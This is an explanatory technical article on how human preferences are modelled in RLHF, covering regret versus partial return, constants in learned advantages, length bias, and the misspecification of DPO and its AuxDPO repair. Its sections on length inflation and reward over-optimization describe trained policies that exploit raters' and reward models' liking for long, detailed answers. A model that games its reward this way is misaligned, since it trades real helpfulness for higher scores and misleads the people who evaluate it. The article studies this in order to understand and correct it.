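Training on the Q-values teaches the model to go right, where it earns a third of a point less. Summing the Q-values on the right counts the later reward twice, once as an expectation at the first step and again when the reward arrives. The advantages add up to exactly the true returns because $\mu$ has an expected return of 0 from the start.

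Adding up the success rates of a solution's steps is the same error, and it rewarded padding in the earlier example. Fixing the number of steps doesn't prevent the problem, which also occurs in Jia and colleagues' task, where there are always two. They call the common practice of using an estimated Q-function as a reward model theoretically incorrect.

### When learned advantages are slightly wrong

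Even if people judge by regret, the highest learned advantage in a state may not be 0, because adding the same constant to every step's score doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length.

In a grid world, an agent can return to the same square, so a wrong constant can have a large effect. Suppose the true advantages in a four-step loop add up to −0.2, and each estimate is too high by 0.1. The learned total for the loop is then +0.2. A policy trained to maximize the learned scores will go around forever, because every lap adds to its return. If the learned total of every loop is negative, the policy will favor ending the episode, even in a task where it should keep going.

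Knox and colleagues tested this prediction in 90 small grid worlds, none larger than ten squares. The best policy ended the episode in 60 of them and continued forever in the other 30. They varied the number of preferences (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the segments (one or two steps) and whether the preferences contained noise, which gave 1,080 runs. In each run, they picked the action that the learned function scored highest and, separately, used the same function's scores as rewards for further training.

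The two uses performed differently in only 75 runs, or 7%. In 73 of those, the direction of the difference matched the prediction based on loops. In the other two, both policies were nearly optimal. (The paper's table of predictions names the opposite winner in each case, apparently by mistake, since this contradicts the reasoning beside it.)

The mistake was therefore usually harmless in these tasks, but it could produce a policy that never reached its goal. Knox and colleagues haven't worked out what determines whether the learned loop totals are positive or negative, so a developer can't easily predict the direction of the bias. They also generated every preference from regret, without human judges, so the experiments measure the harm that would follow if people judged by regret.

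One remedy is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores in that state, which makes the maximum 0. In the 90 grid worlds, this removed every difference between the two uses. But it can do harm if people judge by partial return. With the grader's rewards in the two-token language, it gives aa, ba and bb the same total of 0, so the best response is tied with two others.

A safer remedy is to let segments continue past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for every extra step. These steps have a known value, which helps determine the constant. In 30 larger grid worlds, treating the learned scores as rewards worked poorly without the extra steps, and adding the steps moved the highest score in each state closer to 0. Knox and colleagues are more cautious about this remedy in the published paper than in the preprint. They conclude that the mistaken assumption works in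 tasks of varying length only with this uncommon change to the data, and that an arbitrary bias for or against ending the episode can remain.

### What this implies for text

None of these experiments used language, so the implications for text are inferred from the formulas. A model that only adds tokens never returns to an earlier prefix, so it can't get stuck in a loop in the same sense. But it does decide when to stop, so an error in the constant would appear as a preference for longer or shorter responses.

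Adding a constant to the score of every whole response doesn't change the best policy, because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. The exception is when the developer gives truncated responses a fixed penalty instead of a score. If complete responses average 0 and the penalty is −1, a truncated response receives 1 point less than the average complete response. Adding 5 to the scores of complete responses widens that gap to 6 points.

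Adding a constant $c$ to every token's reward raises the total reward of a $T$-token response by $cT$. With the usual KL penalty of strength $\beta$, this multiplies the response's weight in the best policy by $e^{cT/\beta}$, which normalization doesn't cancel when responses differ in length. With $\beta=0.1$ and $c=0.01$, 100 extra tokens multiply a response's weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A negative constant of the same size would favor short responses just as strongly.

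Fitting a reward model to summed scores constrains a constant added to every score, because comparisons of whole responses with different lengths can reveal it, but fitting to averages leaves it undetermined. The segment method of Yin and colleagues fits averages but maximizes sums. Adding 0.2 to every segment's score raises every average by 0.2 and changes no predicted choice, but it raises the total for a 20-segment response by 2 points more than the total for a 10-segment one.

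Their tests of reward normalization offer some evidence on how much this matters. The table compares four ways of adjusting the segment rewards before PPO:

| Normalization | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted win rate (%) | Average characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 2,446 |
| One mean and spread for all segments | 17.3 | 2,420 |
| Mean and spread of final segments | 20.3 | 2,551 |
| Mean and spread at each relative position | 31.1 | 2,257 |

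Subtracting one overall mean removes any constant that all segments share, but responses stayed almost as long and the win rate fell, so such a constant doesn't explain most of the problem. Adjusting for position worked much better, which suggests that typical scores changed over the course of a response.

DPO's token credits have no free constant, because the model's probabilities for the next token must add up to 1. Raising every credit at a prefix by 0.01 with $\beta=0.1$ would make those probabilities add up to 1.105. DPO can still favor long responses by making the end-of-sequence token less likely, but it has to learn that preference from the data.

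The grid-world problem could also occur in conversations. Annotators compare possible turns that follow the same history, so their choices determine the turns' scores only up to a constant for each history. Standard training treats each turn as a separate task, which makes these constants harmless. If a developer instead added up the scores of all the turns, an extra point per turn would give a ten-turn conversation five more points than a five-turn one, even if the user only wanted a quick answer.

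### Why models write longer answers

Models trained on preferences often become wordy, but this is weak evidence that developers have chosen the wrong preference model, because length bias also appears when each response receives a single score.

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO raised its average response length on Arena-Hard from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Responses grew throughout training. GRPO uses one score per response, so the training involved no per-token constant. The paper attributes the growth to a length bias in the reward.

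The paper's own method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, raised the Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 92.8 while the average response length barely changed, at 1,178 tokens. During training, responses first grew longer and then shorter. Most of the extra length under GRPO was evidently not needed for a high score.

The bias may start with the people who label the data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) traces many gains in reward to longer responses, which exploit raters' preference for detail. In its experiments, responses from ordinary PPO approached the maximum length the model could generate, while a KL penalty kept them shorter. If raters like detail, a reward model that learns this describes their choices correctly, at least for responses of ordinary length. The problem arises when training pushes the policy toward lengths the raters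 never saw.

*ODIN* (2024) warns that raters and AI judges can also make mistakes, giving a high score to a well-formatted, wordy response even when it is less helpful. The method trains a reward model with two outputs, one that correlates with length and one that is as independent of length as possible. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second output. This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length and improved the trained model.

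All three accounts are about what people or reward models favor in a whole response. They would apply whether people judged by partial return or by regret, so fixing the preference model wouldn't remove this bias.

### When DPO cannot express the true reward

DPO assumes that the language model can represent the best policy for people's true preferences. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so the assumption may be false. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what DPO learns when it is false.

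For a single prompt, let $n_{ij}$ be the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, and let $p_{ij}(r)$ be the Bradley-Terry probability that $i$ wins under the scores $r$. With enough data, DPO chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimize

$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{ij}(r^*)\,\|\,p_{ij}(r_\theta)\big),$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward and $r_\theta$ is the model's implicit reward. If some $\theta$ fits every choice, DPO finds it. Otherwise it has to compromise, and it gives more weight to the pairs that appear more often in the data.

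Gopalan and colleagues construct an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. To make the first response more likely than the third, the model must make the second response, the best one, less likely.

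If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, the first wins about 73% of the time, which DPO fits with $\theta=1$ at $\beta=1$. The table shows how the result depends on which pair dominates the data. For comparison, the last row gives the best this model can do on the usual objective (reward minus the KL penalty).

| Source of $\theta$ | $\theta$ | Probability of the best response | Average reward |
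|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, first against third | 1 | 9% | 0.85 |
| DPO, first against second | −0.5 | 51% | 1.20 |
| DPO, second against third | −2 | 87% | 1.75 |
| Best for the usual objective | about −1 | 66% | 1.42 |

The first DPO model is worse than the untrained one, even though the labels are accurate and unlimited. Gopalan and colleagues point out that two-stage training with an accurate reward model couldn't lower the average reward like this. The third DPO model gets the highest reward but moves further from the reference model than the penalty justifies.

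This kind of failure is more serious than confusing partial return with regret, because the policy depends on the mix of pairs, and collecting more labels in the same proportions doesn't help. But a one-parameter model is extremely limited, and the example can't show how often large language models face such conflicts.

### A repair for DPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. These numbers can account for the part of the true reward that the model can't represent. A penalty discourages combinations of these numbers that would change the policy two-stage training should reach. The theory behind this penalty assumes a large $\beta$, which keeps the trained model close to the reference model.

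The experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions from many subjects. One set of models was trained on general chat comparisons from UltraFeedback, and another on pairs of correct and incorrect answers from MMLU-Pro. IPO and DPOP are earlier variants of DPO. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
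|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPOP | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered accuracy in five of the ten subjects the paper lists, including law and history, while training with AuxDPO raised it in all ten. This fits the theory, but training on chat could also have hurt accuracy in those subjects for other reasons. IPO and DPOP beat DPO without adding variables for what the model can't express, so part of AuxDPO's lead may have another cause. The comparison also leaves out two-stage training, whose result AuxDPO aims to reproduce.

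### When DPO and two-stage training agree

Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and two-stage training can reach the same policy if the reward model can express only the scores that the language model's own probabilities can express. Gopalan and colleagues' example seems to conflict with this result, but it allows the reward model to learn the true scores.

In the three-response example, a reward model restricted in the same way would have to give the first and second responses opposite scores. It would learn scores of about 1, −1 and 0 if trained mostly on the first and third responses. Reinforcement learning on those scores would lead to $\theta=1$, the same bad policy as DPO. Training in two stages helps only if the reward model learns something that the policy can't express or would learn less easily.

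Without a reference model, the equivalence holds even when neither model can fit people's choices perfectly (Theorem 2.2).

In practice, the two approaches still differed. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and used the DPO loss throughout, so that a change of algorithm couldn't explain the results. For the two-stage version, a model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, an explicit reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new training pair. Although the reward model had learned from the same human choices as ordinary DPO, GPT-4o preferred the two-stage model's summaries. A second round of this kind even improved a model that had already finished DPO training, without new human labels.

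More training data doesn't seem to explain the gain. Adding enough prompts to nearly triple the number of generated pairs barely changed the win rate. The gain also remained when all the original pairs came from one model, so it didn't depend on a wide variety of responses.

The most relevant test compared three kinds of reward model on held-out human choices. One scored each summary as a whole, another summed the log probabilities of its tokens, and the third used DPO's log ratios to a reference model. Requiring the score to be a sum of token terms lowered accuracy, and adding the reference model lowered it further. The three models ranked in the same order when each was used to choose the best of many generated summaries.

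These results suggest that learning preferences through token probabilities has a disadvantage. They don't show that people judge by something other than a sum of rewards, because any score for a whole response can be written as such a sum by giving the last token the full score and every other token 0. The published version (2026) of the paper describes the disadvantage as needing more data than two-stage training.

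### Is a verdict the sum of its parts?

The question is meaningful only if the parts have scores that don't simply adjust to match the verdict. People might then compare the sum of those scores, their average or something else. Partial return and regret are both sums, so neither would be the right model if people compared averages.

Suppose one answer has two segments worth 0.9 each, and another has the same two segments plus a third worth 0.3. The longer answer has the higher sum (2.1 against 1.8) but the lower average (0.7 against 0.9). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would choose the longer answer about 57% of the time if they judge by sums and about 45% of the time if they judge by averages.

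Yin and colleagues chose averages after looking at examples from their training data. In one example, the prompt asks which tree species live longest. The chosen response names bristlecone pines and gives their age, while the rejected one discusses climate and soil in general terms. The chosen response seems to have higher average quality, but the two are about equally long, so a sum would also favor it. Yin and colleagues say that the right way to combine the scores depends on the task and the dataset.

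Raters' preference for detail fits sums better than averages, because another sentence of ordinary quality can raise a sum but not an average. It could also reflect a simple preference for length. None of this tests partial return against regret on text. Knox and colleagues favored regret based on human choices in a driving game whose rules gave every move a known reward. The parts of a paragraph have no known rewards, so anyone repeating the comparison with text would first have to decide what each part is worth.
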